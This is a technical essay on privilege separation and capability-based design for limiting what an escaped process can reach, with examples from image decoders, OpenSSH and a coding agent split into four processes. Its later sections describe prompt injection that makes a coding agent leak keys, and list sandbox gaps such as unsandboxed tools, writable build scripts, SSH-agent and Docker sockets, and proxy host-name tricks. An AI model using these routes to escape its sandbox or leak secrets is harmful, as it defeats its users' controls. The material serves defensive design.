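# Minimal-privilege subprocesses and capability-based communication as limits on what an escaped process can reach

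## What a process may do, and what code gains by escaping a sandbox

Programs read web pages, attachments, pictures and network messages that come from strangers. A flaw in the code that reads this data can let an attacker run their own code. Designers therefore put risky code in a sandbox, a set of enforced limits on what the code may read, write, run or contact. Sandboxes also have flaws, and an attacker whose code gets past one controls an escaped process. The harm the attacker can then do depends on the reach of that process, meaning everything it can affect, either directly or by getting other processes to act for it.

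Privilege separation limits what an escaped process can reach. Engineers divide a program into several processes, leave each one only the rights its job needs, and let them communicate only through a few specified channels. OpenSSH, the standard program for logging in to remote machines, and the Chromium web browser both work this way.

Suppose a user opens a picture from a website in an image viewer. A part of the viewer called the decoder turns the compressed file into a grid of coloured pixels. If the file declares a width of 100 pixels but supplies data for 10,000, a decoder that doesn't check for the mismatch writes the excess over neighbouring memory. A skilled attacker can choose the excess data so that it redirects the program, which gives the attacker control of the decoder.

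### Processes and the kernel

A process is a running program with its own memory. The kernel, the core of the operating system, keeps that memory separate from the memory of other processes and controls all of the process's access to files, devices, the network and other processes.

The arrangement depends on hardware. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes a simple version. A processor register holds two numbers marking the range of memory that the current program may use, and the hardware checks every memory reference against them. Only a program running with a "privileged" bit switched on may change the register. An ordinary program can switch the bit on only through an instruction that at the same time transfers control to the supervisor (now called the kernel) at a planned entry point. Modern processors divide memory much more finely,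 but the entry point is still used in the form of the system call, which a process has to make to open a file, start a program or connect to the network.

These boundaries surround whole processes, so the decoder shares its memory and rights with the rest of the viewer, including the menus and settings. Once an attacker controls the decoder, the kernel cannot distinguish the attacker's system calls from the viewer's.

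### Ambient authority

Unix-like systems decide most requests by user account. Each process carries the numeric ID of the user it runs as, plus those of the user's groups, and the kernel compares these with the file's owner and permissions. The kernel does not consider which program the process is running in this comparison. Traditionally, according to the Linux man-pages' *capabilities(7)*, processes with user ID 0 (the administrator, called root or the superuser) bypass all of the kernel's permission checks, while other processes are subject to them in full.

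So the viewer may open every file its user may open, although its job is to show one picture. Code running in its decoder can read the user's email, copy private keys and delete documents. In a 2012 talk, Apple gave developers the example of an imaginary app for watching grass grow. An attacker who exploited it could read the user's email, steal all their files and collect their browsing history. User accounts protect people from one another, but most computers, as the speaker observed, now have a single user.

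In *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003), Miller, Yee and Shapiro use the term ambient authority for rights that a program exercises without selecting them. They compare this to a world of doors without keys, where a door opens for anyone entitled to pass. The Unix call that opens a file works this way. The program supplies a name but no credential, and the call succeeds or fails depending on who is running the program. An attacker in the decoder therefore only needs to know or guess a file's name, and many valuable files have the same name on every machine.

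Operating systems have added ways to give a program less access than its user has. Apple introduced a sandbox called Seatbelt in 2007 and developed it into a fuller sandbox in 2011, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *The app sandbox and how it protects* (2016). A Mac app in that sandbox has its own private folder and, as Apple's *Protecting user data with App Sandbox* explains, no unrestricted access to the user's home folder.

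### Capabilities

The alternative to ambient authority is to give a process each right separately. A capability is an unforgeable reference to one object together with the rights to use it. Saltzer and Schroeder compared it to a ticket, which proves by itself that the holder may have access. Miller and colleagues stress that a capability both identifies the object and conveys permission to use it. A file name only identifies the object, so the kernel must look up the permission elsewhere, usually in the user's account.

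A Unix file descriptor, the number by which a process refers to an open file or connection, is close to a capability. The number is an index into a table that the kernel keeps for that process. If the viewer opens a picture for reading and passes the descriptor to a separate decoder process, the decoder can read that picture. It can't reach other files by guessing numbers, because its table has no entries for them. The decoder must also have lost its ordinary right to open files by name, or an attacker who controls it could open other files that way. Miller and colleagues call descriptors almost equivalent to true capabilities. One reason they are not fully equivalent is that processes pass descriptors through sockets, and ordinary permission lists govern who may connect to a socket.

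On a Mac, a sandboxed app can hold an entitlement, Apple's word for a declared permission, that covers only files the user picks in an Open or Save dialog. The system runs a tightly controlled version of that dialog for sandboxed apps. Choosing a file grants the app access to it, so the user doesn't have to answer a separate permission prompt.

In what follows, "capability" always means the unforgeable reference, not the Linux feature of the same name. That feature, introduced in version 2.2, splits the superuser's powers into units that an administrator can switch on and off separately. One unit, CAP_CHOWN, is the power to change the owner of any file on the system. Another, CAP_SYS_ADMIN, covers so many operations that the Linux man-pages suggest it could plausibly be called "the new root". No unit refers to a particular file, so none can grant access to one picture and no other. An ordinary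 image viewer normally holds none of these powers, so removing them all does nothing to protect the user's documents.

### Least privilege and planning for compromise

The principle of least privilege, or minimal privilege, is that a process should have only the rights its job needs. Saltzer stated it in 1974 for programs and "every privileged user", in wording that Seamons (2017) reproduces in course slides. His 1975 paper with Schroeder extended it to all users, each of whom should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder argued that the rule limits the damage from an accident or error and reduces the number of programs that someone must audit when a question of misuse comes up.

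Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that "no one knows how to build a system without flaws" and offered least privilege as one of eight principles for making flaws fewer and less serious. Course notes from MIT's *Privilege Separation* (2023) recommend assuming that exploitable bugs remain, planning for the compromise of each component, and limiting what each one can damage. The notes also describe strict least privilege as often burdensome and as a design goal that is hard to reach.

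Flaws in image decoders support this pessimism. In 2023, a flaw in WebP image handling allowed attackers to run code remotely. The Hacker News reported in October 2026 that crafted image files could lead to command execution through Pillow (*Critical Flaw in Python's Popular Pillow Image Library Allows Code Execution*). The same year, the security firm Hacktron published *HEIF Heist*, which describes attacks on services that decode HEIF and AVIF images and lists code execution at Slack and Meta and in GitHub's enterprise product. The vulnerable decoders were written in C and C++, which leave memory checks largely to the programmer, and many services had acquired them indirectly, inside other packages.

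Languages that rule out most memory errors, such as Rust, prevent many such bugs. GNOME, the project behind a popular Linux desktop, uses an image-loading system called glycin in its default viewer, and most of glycin's decoders are newly written in Rust. The exceptions include the decoders for HEIF and AVIF, which still rely on libheif, one of the C++ libraries that Hacktron names. GNOME's developers also sandbox the decoders, and for these formats the sandbox is the main protection.

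Sandboxed programs also tend to regain rights over time. *sandboxes* (The Eclectic Light Company, 2026) describes a hypothetical image editor that starts with access to the files its user selects. Its developers then request access to the whole Pictures folder, and later to the camera. Each request is reasonable for an image editor, but granting it also lets an attacker who has compromised the editor reach more.

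### Escape from a limit inside the process

What an escaped process gains depends on which limit failed. Some limits exist only as code within the process they restrict. For example, a script interpreter may refuse to open files for the scripts it runs. In an AI agent, a language model chooses actions, such as shell commands, and software carries them out. That software may check each command against a list of permitted ones. The kernel enforces neither rule, so code that gets around one has all the rights of the process.

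Ghostscript, which interprets the PostScript page-description language, has its own sandbox for the files it processes. In November 2026, The Hacker News reported a flaw through which a crafted file could escape that sandbox and run commands on a server (*Researchers Demonstrate Ghostscript Sandbox-Escape RCE via Crafted File Uploads in Popular Apps*). Many common applications pass uploaded files to Ghostscript, so an attacker needed only to upload a crafted file.

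Limits inside a process can still be useful. Firefox confines some of its media decoders with WebAssembly, a code format that restricts a program to its own region of memory, so an attacker using a malicious picture has to get past that restriction before doing anything else. But what the attacker can do afterwards depends on the rights of the surrounding process, which minimal privilege reduces.

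In an image viewer, glycin runs a separate decoder process for each image file. Outside Flatpak, a Linux packaging system with its own sandbox, the decoder can read only the necessary parts of the file system and cannot write to them. It has no direct network access, limited memory and a short list of permitted system calls. It receives the image data over a socket. An attacker who takes over the decoder with a malicious image can read that image, which they already have, and send back false pixels. SVG files are an exception because they may refer to other images stored beside them, so glycin also gives the decoder access to the folder containing the SVG. A malicious SVG in a crowded downloads folder therefore puts more files at risk than a malicious JPEG in the same folder.

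### Escape through a helper

A process with so few rights needs other processes to act for it. Chromium's *Linux Sandboxing* describes renderers, the processes that turn web pages into something visible, as "likely to be compromised". They run with few privileges and request resources from the main browser process. The browser process is a helper, meaning a process that has more rights than the sandboxed process and acts on its requests. Helpers in other systems are called brokers, monitors, proxies, supervisors or daemons.

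Suppose the viewer opens any file its decoder names and sends back the contents, so that drawings can include other images. The kernel still blocks the decoder from opening the user's private keys directly, but the decoder can get them by asking the viewer. It can again read any file the user can, without breaking any kernel rule. The viewer has become a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own rights for a caller that lacks them.

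Escaped code gains less when a helper accepts a narrower set of requests. MIT's notes describe a helper that holds a secret signing key and offers two operations, signing a message and returning the public key. An attacker who controls the application cannot extract the secret key but can use the helper to sign any number of messages, which may be serious enough if the helper signs certificates that browsers trust.

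The worse case is a flaw in how the helper handles messages. An attacker who controls the decoder might make it report false image dimensions and so corrupt the viewer's memory, much as the picture corrupted the decoder's. The attacker then controls the viewer and has all of its rights. The channel connects the two processes and permits only a fixed set of requests, so its design matters as much as the rights removed from the decoder. A good channel carries few kinds of request, and the helper checks every request as if an attacker had written it.

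### Escape through the kernel

The kernel can have flaws too, and a process can sometimes trigger one with an unusual system call. An attacker who succeeds gains the kernel's power over the machine and can read any process's memory and any user's files. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that a mistake by the supervisor could leave a user program with the privileged bit switched on.

Minimal privilege does not contain an escape that takes over the kernel. The kernel records which rights the decoder has, and an attacker who controls the kernel can rewrite those records or skip the checks. A well-designed channel does not help either, since the attacker no longer has to send requests through it. Only a boundary outside that kernel can still contain the attacker, such as a virtual machine, which runs a separate kernel for the untrusted code.

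Filtering system calls can make the kernel harder to attack from inside the sandbox. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* notes that every process can make a large number of system calls, many of which it never uses. Seccomp lets a process install a filter, which the kernel runs on each system call before carrying it out. Chromium uses seccomp as the second of two sandbox layers. The first removes access to files, the network and other processes, and the second protects the kernel from malicious code.

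An image decoder has to read its input, obtain memory and return a result. It does not need to mount a disk or trace another process. If a system-call filter blocks those calls, the decoder cannot trigger flaws in the kernel code behind them. To compromise the kernel with a malicious picture, an attacker then needs one bug in the decoder and another in the kernel code that the permitted calls still reach.

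## Listing what an escaped process could reach

Before limiting what a process can reach, a designer has to find out what it can already reach. This is rarely obvious, because most of a process's rights come from its user account, the login session and the program that started it. An inventory lists, for each process, everything the kernel would let it use and every other process that would accept data from it.

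Coding agents are AI agents that write and test software, usually by running shell commands on a developer's own computer. According to *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), an unrestricted command can reach the network, read secrets, rewrite a project's history and install packages, all with the user's privileges. An attacker may not need a software flaw to use those privileges. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes an attack, known as prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in a project's documentation. The commands it runs inherit the keys in its environment and send them to the attacker. The list of what an escaped process could reach applies to this agent too, even though it has not escaped, because the attacker is choosing its commands.

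### Taking the inventory

The inventory has to cover each process separately, because the parts of one product often have different rights. Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, has an optional sandbox for shell commands and any processes they start. Its built-in tools for reading and editing files run outside that sandbox, as do hooks (commands that run automatically at set moments) and local MCP servers (small programs that give the agent extra tools). If a user denies sandboxed commands access to a folder, the built-in Read tool can still open it.

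On Linux, most of the information is available through a few standard commands and `/proc`, a directory in which the kernel presents data about running processes. In this table, PID is the process number.

| What to list | Where to look on Linux |
|---|---|
| Files the process can read or write | `find / -readable` and `find / -writable` |
| File descriptors it inherited | `/proc/PID/fd` |
| Secrets in environment variables | `/proc/PID/environ` |
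| Secrets in files | `~/.ssh`, `~/.aws`, `~/.git-credentials`, `.env` files in projects |
| Local sockets and service names | `ss -xl`, `ss -tl`, `busctl list`, `busctl --user list` |
| Shared memory | `/proc/PID/maps`, `/dev/shm`, `ipcs -m` |
| Other processes of the same user | `ps -u USER`, `/proc/sys/kernel/yama/ptrace_scope` |
| Network destinations | Firewall and proxy rules, then trial connections |

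The file searches and trial connections should run inside the sandbox, under the same account and limits as the process, because an administrator's terminal may show different files and a different network.

Files usually make up the longest part of the list. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's sandbox by default lets a command write only to the current working directory but read almost the whole computer. A private key in the home directory is therefore readable unless someone has denied access to it. Writable files should be listed separately, because some of them will later run as programs. Anthropic warns about write access to shell startup files such as `.bashrc` and to directories that hold executables. A process that can edit `.bashrc` can make any command run outside the sandbox the next time the user opens a terminal.

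A child process inherits its parent's open file descriptors unless the parent has marked them to close when a new program starts. A child that inherits an open database file can keep using it after losing the right to open that file by name, so a check of file permissions would miss this access.

Environment variables spread in a similar way. A child process inherits a copy of its parent's environment, according to the Linux man-pages' *environ(7)*, so a key set in a login shell goes to every program the user starts from that shell. Some programs read a key at startup and then delete the variable, but the key may still be in the process's `/proc/pid/environ` file. According to *proc_pid_environ(5)* (2026), that file shows the environment as it was when the program started and does not reflect later changes.

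A local socket connects processes on the same machine, so an inventory of reachable sockets needs to include what the process at the other end of each one can do. Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers, relies on a background process (a daemon) that normally runs as root. According to Docker's documentation, anyone who controls the daemon can start a container with the machine's whole file system mounted inside it, and can then change any file. Write access to the daemon's socket, `/var/run/docker.sock`, therefore amounts to full control of the machine, which an inventory should state alongside the path. Processes can also reach desktop services by name over a message bus called D-Bus, and these services often include the keyring that stores the user's passwords.

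Shared memory belongs on the list because it lets one process change data that another is reading, without sending a message.

Processes of the same user can often get at each other directly. The Linux kernel documentation's *Yama* gives the example of a compromised chat program that attaches to the user's browser or SSH sessions, as a debugger would, and extracts credentials. The `ptrace_scope` setting controls such attachment:

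- At 0, a process may attach to most others under the same account.
- At 1, it may attach only to its own descendants, unless the target has named it as a debugger.
- At 2, only a process with a special administrative right may attach.
- At 3, no process may attach.

Some programs that hold secrets, including `ssh-agent`, refuse attachment whatever the setting. Even at a setting of 1, a process that cannot read another process's memory may still be able to read the keys in that process's starting environment. The kernel treats reading memory as a form of attachment, but it applies a weaker check, which Yama does not tighten, to the `environ` file.

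Network destinations are hard to list completely because an unrestricted process can try any address. The list should start from the firewall or proxy rules, if there are any, and include services on the same machine, which often accept local connections without a password.

*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) offers a checklist of what AI agents may affect. Besides files, processes and the network, it includes browser sessions and cookies, cloud accounts, code repositories and the systems that build and release software from them, the agent's stored memory, and physical devices. Many of these are outside the local machine, and the process can reach them with a token it holds, so the inventory needs to record what each secret unlocks.

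### Permission and authority

The inventory so far mostly covers what a process may do itself. Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, calls this permission and distinguishes it from authority, which also includes the effects a program can cause through others. In Miller's example, Alice has permission to write to the password file and Bob does not, but Bob is allowed to talk to Alice, and she writes whatever text he asks her to. Bob therefore has authority to write to the file, even though a list of his permissions would not include it.

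Alan Karp gave a more everyday example in the discussion started by Nicol (2026), in *Permity*. Only a web server and its administrator have permission to read the file that contains a home page, but the server sends the file's contents to anyone who requests the page. Someone who looked only at permissions might wrongly conclude that the file is a safe place for secrets. Karp also pointed out that authority can change while permissions stay the same. If a new version of a helper accepts one more kind of request, every process that may call that helper gains authority. An inventory therefore needs rechecking after a helper is updated, even if nobody has changed the sandbox.

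Not all writers use the words this way. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller and colleagues define authority as a subject's ability to access a resource. Miller observed that the principle of least privilege is also ambiguous, since it could mean least permission or least authority, and that there is "an enormous difference between the two". A decoder with almost no permissions can have a great deal of authority if its helper readily carries out its requests.

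Authority is also harder to calculate than permission. It is easy to check whether Bob currently has permission to use a file, but that check doesn't cover indirect access. Calculating exactly what Bob could eventually cause is intractable, because it depends on the behaviour of every program between Bob and the file. Miller instead calculates an overestimate, and if it does not include the file, Bob cannot reach the file by any permitted route.

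The crudest overestimate uses only the pattern of connections and assumes that every program is hostile. It is safe and easy to calculate, but it rules out many acceptable designs. A closer estimate also uses what is known about how some of the programs behave, for example that Alice will only append lines to a log. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later defined these ideas formally in a small programming calculus.

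### Designed reach and worst-case reach

A designer can apply the same reasoning to processes with two calculations. Let H(p) be the set of rights that process p holds according to the inventory. Let S(q, p) be the set of operations that another process q will perform when p asks. The designed reach of p is everything it holds plus everything others will do for it:

D(p) = H(p) ∪ S(q₁, p) ∪ S(q₂, p) ∪ …

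For the worst case, draw an arrow from p to q whenever p can send data to q. Let C(p) contain p itself and every process that can be reached from p by following arrows. The worst-case reach of p is everything that those processes hold:

W(p) = the union of H(q) for every q in C(p)

Arrows show the direction in which data flows, regardless of which process made the request. A malformed reply can exploit a bug in the process that asked for it, so most channels need an arrow in each direction. If p writes a file or a region of shared memory that q later reads, there is also an arrow from p to q.

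The designed reach D(p) always lies within the worst-case reach W(p), because a helper acts either with its own rights or by sending a request to another process in the chain. The difference between them is the set of rights that helpers hold but are not designed to give away. If a helper signs messages with a secret key, the caller's designed reach includes getting messages signed, while its worst-case reach also includes the key itself.

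Worst-case reach is close to Miller's crude estimate, and designed reach resembles Miller's closer one. A designer can trust designed reach less than the closer estimate, though, because it describes only what the programs were meant to do, while Miller's estimate depends on reasoning about what they actually do. If a helper has a bug, an attacker's real reach falls between D(p) and W(p).

W(p) is pessimistic because it assumes that an attacker can take over any process that reads the attacker's data. A helper that accepts only a number from 1 to 5 is much harder to take over than one that parses whole documents, but W(p) treats them the same. This assumption means that nobody has to judge the quality of the helper's code, and a program can compute W(p) for every process in a team of agents with a simple graph search.

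The arrows have to include connections that a process could make later. In a pure capability system, as Miller and colleagues explain, Alice can give Bob access to Carol only if Alice already has access to both of them, so two groups of processes with no connection between them will stay unconnected. An ordinary Unix process, however, can connect to any socket whose name it has and whose permissions allow it, so a diagram of only the currently open connections would miss those it could still make.

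This graph leaves out the kernel because every process makes system calls, so an arrow to the kernel would give every process a worst-case reach that covers the whole machine. Treating a kernel compromise as a separate case is more useful.

### How rights spread

The take-grant model, developed in the 1970s, shows rights moving from one process to another, which the graph above does not. Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976) argued in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security* that simple protection rules can interact in extremely complex ways, so people who reason about them informally overlook routes an attacker could use.

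The model represents a system as a graph. Some points are active subjects, such as users or processes, and others are passive objects, such as files. Labelled arrows show who holds which rights over what. Two of the rights, take and grant, allow other rights to move, and four rules govern every change:

- Take: if x has the take right over y, x can acquire any right that y holds.
- Grant: if x has the grant right over y, x can give y any right that x holds.
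- Create: x can make a new subject or object and have any rights over it.
- Remove: x can give up rights that it holds.

On Linux, attaching to another process as a debugger resembles taking, because the debugger can then use everything that process holds. Sending an open file descriptor through a socket resembles granting.

These rules have a result that is easy to overlook. Suppose a supervisor has the take right over a sandboxed process, and the sandboxed process has no rights over the supervisor. The supervisor may also read a secret key. Control appears to run in one direction only, yet the sandboxed process can obtain the right to read the key if the supervisor cooperates:

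1. The sandboxed process creates an object, with take and grant rights over it.
2. The supervisor takes the grant right over that object from the sandboxed process.
3. The supervisor grants the object its own right to read the key.
4. The sandboxed process takes that right from the object.

Bishop, in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, concludes that when two subjects cooperate, it doesn't matter which way the arrow between them points or whether it is labeled take or grant. Bishop calls a group of subjects joined by these arrows an island, and each member can get any right that another member has. A supervisor that an attacker has taken over will cooperate, so debugging rights and channels that carry descriptors should count in both directions when both ends might be compromised.

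No algorithm can decide whether a particular right can leak in an arbitrary access-control system. For take-grant systems, *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security* (Lipton and Snyder, 1977) gives conditions that let an algorithm decide this in time proportional to the size of the graph.

Information can also leak when no one gains a new access right. *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System* (Bishop and Snyder, 1979) describes two users, Baker and Charlie, who share a mailbox file. Charlie can read a private file and Baker can't. If Charlie copies the private file into the mailbox, Baker can read the copy without having a right to the original. Bishop and Snyder call a transfer of the right itself de jure and a transfer of only the information de facto. They prove that information cannot flow along a path with two adjacent passive objects. For example,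 a secret file can leak into a log only through a process that has access to both, so a designer tracing leaks of a secret can begin with the processes that can read it.

Bishop and Snyder assume that everyone who could help with a transfer will do so. They call this assumption prudent but perhaps not very realistic, and suggest counting how many cooperating subjects a transfer needs, since larger groups are harder to recruit. An attacker recruits processes by compromising them, and each compromise usually requires a separate flaw, so a designer can use the number of compromises needed as a rough measure of difficulty.

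### A coding agent with ten resources

The following example is constructed. A developer runs a coding agent on a laptop that has ten resources worth protecting:

- the workspace, meaning the folder that contains the project
- the rest of the home directory
- the SSH key, which logs in to other machines
- the API key for the language model
- the git token, which allows changes to the project's online repository
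- the package registry, from which the agent downloads software libraries
- the open internet
- the container daemon's socket
- the user's other processes
- the browser profile, with its cookies and saved logins

At first the agent is a single process under the developer's account. Ordinary file permissions give it access to the workspace, the rest of the home directory, the SSH key and the browser profile. The model key and the git token are in its environment, and nothing restricts its network access. The developer has joined the `docker` group to avoid typing a password, which Docker warns grants root-level privileges. `ptrace_scope` is 0, so the agent can attach to the developer's other programs. An attacker who controls the agent can reach all 10 resources.

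The developer then divides the agent into four processes. A coordinating process exchanges text with the model and decides which commands to run. A command runner executes them, and two helpers handle packages and git.

| Process | What it holds | What it does for the command runner |
|---|---|---|
| Command runner | Workspace | (not applicable) |
| Package helper | Package registry, open internet | Downloads a package by name |
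| Git helper | Git token | Pushes commits to one branch |
| Coordinating process | Model API key | Passes command output to the model |

None of the four processes holds any of the other five resources. The package helper has unrestricted network access because packages come from many hosts, and only its own code limits it to what the registry lists. A firewall outside the other processes restricts the git helper to the repository's host and the coordinating process to the model provider. The command runner has no network access of its own.

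An attacker is most likely to get in through the command runner, which executes code from the project and its packages. The next table shows what more the attacker can reach with each further compromise.

| What the attacker controls | Resources added | Total |
|---|---|---|
| The undivided agent | All ten | 10 |
| The command runner | Workspace | 1 |
| Also the package and git helpers | Package registry, open internet, git token | 4 |
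| Also the coordinating process | Model API key | 5 |
| Also the kernel | Rest of the home directory, SSH key, container-daemon socket, other processes, browser profile | 10 |

The command runner's designed reach is the workspace plus three operations: downloading a package, pushing to one branch and sending command output to the model. Its worst-case reach is five resources, because it can send data to all three other processes. An attacker could still do harm within the designed reach by pushing malicious code to the permitted branch. But an attacker who controls only the command runner cannot copy the git token and use it elsewhere.

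The table also helps in comparing possible changes. If the developer could use a firewall rule to restrict the package helper to the registry, the attacker would lose access to the open internet. The total reached would drop from 4 to 3 once the helpers were compromised, and from 5 to 4 once the coordinating process was. If the coordinating process kept the developer's ordinary rights, the command runner would still hold only one resource, but its worst-case reach would be 10 even without a kernel flaw. An agent is in this position when only its shell commands are sandboxed and the program that reads their output runs as the user.

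A count of resources doesn't reflect that some are more dangerous than others. An attacker with only the container daemon's socket could start a container with access to the entire disk and obtain nearly everything else from there. A command runner that held only the workspace and that socket would score 2 but be almost as dangerous as the undivided agent.

### Entries that people commonly miss

Some items are easy to leave out because they don't look like rights, or because a setting appears to cover them.

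- The workspace can be a channel to the developer's own programs. *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) treats a compromised coding agent as an adversary that, among other things, leaves files for the developer's tools to run. If the developer runs a build script that the agent has altered, the script has all the developer's rights. In the example, this one arrow would raise the command runner's worst-case reach from 5 to 10 with no kernel flaw, so the figure of 5 assumes that the developer runs the project's code only inside the sandbox. According to Grida's *Sandbox Runtime (srt)*, the open-source runtime beneath Claude Code's sandbox always blocks writes to shell startup files, version-control hooks and editor configuration. Build scripts and tests can't go on such a list, because changing them is part of the agent's job.

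- A key may be usable even if its file is unreadable. An SSH agent is a background process that holds the user's key and signs login requests sent to its socket. A process that can connect to the socket can log in to other machines as the user without seeing the key. On Linux the socket is typically at `/run/user/<uid>/keyring/ssh`, according to Apache Magpie, an open-source project. Its notes add that recent versions of Claude Code prevent sandboxed commands on Linux from creating this type of socket at all.

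- Docker has more than one way in. The containerd daemon, which works beneath Docker, has its own socket, usually at `/run/containerd/containerd.sock`. iximiuz Labs also lists TCP port 2375, on which Docker can be set to accept commands without checking who sent them. Blocking `docker.sock` closes neither.

- Some Unix sockets have no file. Linux allows "abstract" sockets, which have a name but do not appear in the file system, so rules about files do not affect them. A process can connect to them whenever it shares a network namespace (the kernel's separate view of the network) with the process that is listening. The *Security Policy* of one sandbox for computing clusters lists this as a known limitation of two common Linux sandboxing tools, bubblewrap and Firejail.

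- The agent's own model key is a secret too. It is easy to think of the key as part of the agent, but *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026) warns that a hostile agent could send a third party the very key it uses to reach the model. In the example, the command runner has no copy of it.

- A permitted website may also be open to the attacker. Anthropic cautions that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can create a path for stolen data, since anyone may have an account there. Claude Code's standard proxy also judges each connection by the host name that the program supplies and does not inspect the encrypted traffic. A program may therefore be able to name a permitted host and reach a different one.

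- The sandbox may not be running. Claude Code's is off until the user enables it. By default, if it cannot start, perhaps because a required package is missing, Claude Code shows a warning and runs the commands without it. Users can also exempt particular commands, and Anthropic suggests doing this for `docker`, which does not work inside the sandbox. The settings files alone cannot confirm the inventory. Someone has to try a forbidden read and a forbidden connection from the process itself.

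## Deciding where to divide the program

After identifying which rights a program has, the designer decides which parts of it should keep them. A process boundary is useful between parts that need different rights. It achieves little between two processes with the same rights and data, because an attacker who takes over one would gain nothing more by taking over the other.

MIT's *Privilege separation in OpenSSH*, a set of lecture notes, lists five grounds for dividing a program: the service or type of data, the user, how buggy the code is likely to be, how exposed it is to direct attack, and what privilege it needs. In practice, designers isolate the code that parses hostile input or the code that holds a secret, or they give each user, site or task its own process. Large programs often do more than one.

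### Choosing what to isolate

Attackers often get in through code that parses untrusted input, and this code, like the image decoder described earlier, needs very few rights. Even after it is isolated, the main program still has to distrust its output. A grid of pixels is easy to check, but if the decoder returned something as complicated as its input, such as a document with fonts and embedded pictures, the main program would need another parser, which the attacker could try to exploit too.

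A small process can hold a secret, such as a key or the password database, and perform a few operations on it for the rest of the program. This protects the secret from bugs anywhere else in the program, including in code nobody suspected. It works well for signing and for checking passwords, where the caller needs only a signature or a yes or no, but badly when the caller needs the secret itself. A program that displays private messages has to receive them, so a helper process can only limit which ones it receives.

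Separate processes for each user, site or task suit a program that needs the same kind of right over many objects. A mail server must be able to open every mailbox, but it needs only one while it serves one person. Chromium separates websites for a similar reason. This division does not protect a user whose process an attacker has taken over, and it is awkward where users share data. MIT describes OpenSSH as unusual in that its connections are largely independent. Web applications, by contrast, have databases and other long-running services that handle requests from all users.

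In *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) start dividing a program by identifying the operations that need privilege, which are usually few compared with the rest. A designer can do this function by function, noting whether each one handles outside data and which rights in the inventory it uses. Functions that handle outside data and use no special rights go into the restricted process. Functions that handle outside data and also use special rights are difficult, and the designer has to split them. Checking a password is an example, because the password comes from outside and the check needs the password database. The restricted process can decode the network message and extract the password, while the privileged process only compares it with the stored record.

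### What a boundary costs

Two parts of one process can share a data structure by passing its address. After a split, the sender has to turn the structure into a message, and the receiver has to rebuild it and check each field. For an isolated parser, this overhead depends on how much data the parser produces. A process that holds a key usually adds little overhead, because requests and signatures are short and infrequent. Giving every user or task its own process takes more memory, and each process may need its own copy of data that the program used to store once.

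Dividing a program also makes it harder to debug, because a fault can begin in one process and show up in another. Until version 10.0, OpenSSH's server lost some log messages from soon after its subprocesses started (OpenSSH, 2025). The same version fixed a bug that could stop the server from accepting any connections if its configuration file was long enough. The server sends its configuration to a subprocess through a socket, a step an undivided server would not need, and the code worked only if the whole configuration fit in the socket's buffer.

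The boundary also creates an interface that someone has to defend. If a proposed division needs dozens of complicated requests between processes, the designer has probably put the boundary in the wrong place.

### OpenSSH's monitor and worker

An OpenSSH server accepts connections from any machine that can reach it. Before Provos and colleagues divided it, one process handled each connection and ran as root throughout. It could need root's powers at any time, for instance to use the host key (the private key that proves the server's identity) or to create a pseudo-terminal, the device through which a remote user types commands. The same process decoded packets and decompressed data from people who had not logged in. A bug in any of this code could let a stranger take control of the machine.

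In the divided version, the process for each connection becomes a monitor, which keeps root's rights and stays away from the network traffic. It starts a second process, here called the worker, to deal with the client. Before accepting any data, the worker gives up its rights in two steps:

1. It changes the root of its file system to an empty directory in which it cannot create files.
2. It changes its user and group IDs to ones that nothing else uses.

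The order matters because only root can take the first step. Workers for different connections share an otherwise unused account, which would normally let one attach to another as a debugger. The operating system prevents this by marking any process that has switched from root to another user, so that only root can attach to it or send it signals.

The worker and the monitor communicate through a pair of connected sockets. Each request starts with a 32-bit length and an 8-bit request type. The monitor tracks the login's progress and accepts only requests that belong to the current stage.

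| Stage | What the worker may request | What it gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Key exchange | Parameters for the exchange, once | Values from a file it cannot open |
| Key exchange | A signature on the exchange, once | The signature |
| Naming the user | A check of the user name, once | Whether that user may log in |
| Proving identity | A check of a password | Yes or no |
| Proving identity | A check that a public key is acceptable, then of a signature made with it | Yes or no to each |
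| After login | Parameters and a signature for a new key exchange | The values and the signature |
| After login | A pseudo-terminal | An open file descriptor |

The monitor shuts down if the worker makes a request that the current stage does not allow. An attacker who takes over the worker at the start of a connection therefore cannot try passwords until the key exchange is over and the monitor has checked a user name.

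For signatures, the monitor works like the signing helper described earlier. During the key exchange, the server has to sign a hash of the values exchanged with the client. The worker sends the hash to the monitor and gets back only the signature. An attacker who controls the worker can misuse this once per connection before login. MIT's notes call that slightly worrying, because the attacker could impersonate the server in another connection happening at the same time. The signature is useless for later connections because each involves new random values.

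The monitor itself also determines whether a login has succeeded. In challenge-response login, where the user must answer a fresh challenge, the monitor creates the challenge, stores it and checks the answer. If the worker chose the challenge, an attacker who controlled the worker could reuse an old challenge with a known answer.

### Changing identity after login

After a successful login, the worker needs the user's rights, but it has already given up root, and Unix has no portable way for an unprivileged process to become another user. Provos and colleagues solve this by ending the worker and having the monitor start a new one, which switches to the user's account. The new worker must continue the same encrypted connection, so the old one first exports its encryption keys, packet counters, buffered network data and compression state.

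"Exporting state is messy", they write, and compression was the messiest part. The zlib library compresses the connection as one continuous stream, using a dictionary built from everything sent so far, so a new worker could not start with an empty dictionary. They gave zlib a special memory allocator that placed its data in memory shared with the monitor. The monitor passed this memory to the new worker, which also unpacked the rest of the exported state, so corrupted data from a compromised worker would do its damage in a process with only the user's rights.

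They also considered a design with three processes, in which the original worker would keep running to handle encryption and a second worker would run the user's commands. Nothing would need exporting, but every login would require another process, and all the data would also have to pass between the two workers. They saw only a small gain in security, because anyone who attacks the encryption code after logging in can already run commands as that user. But the extra process could help on servers that restrict which commands a user may run.

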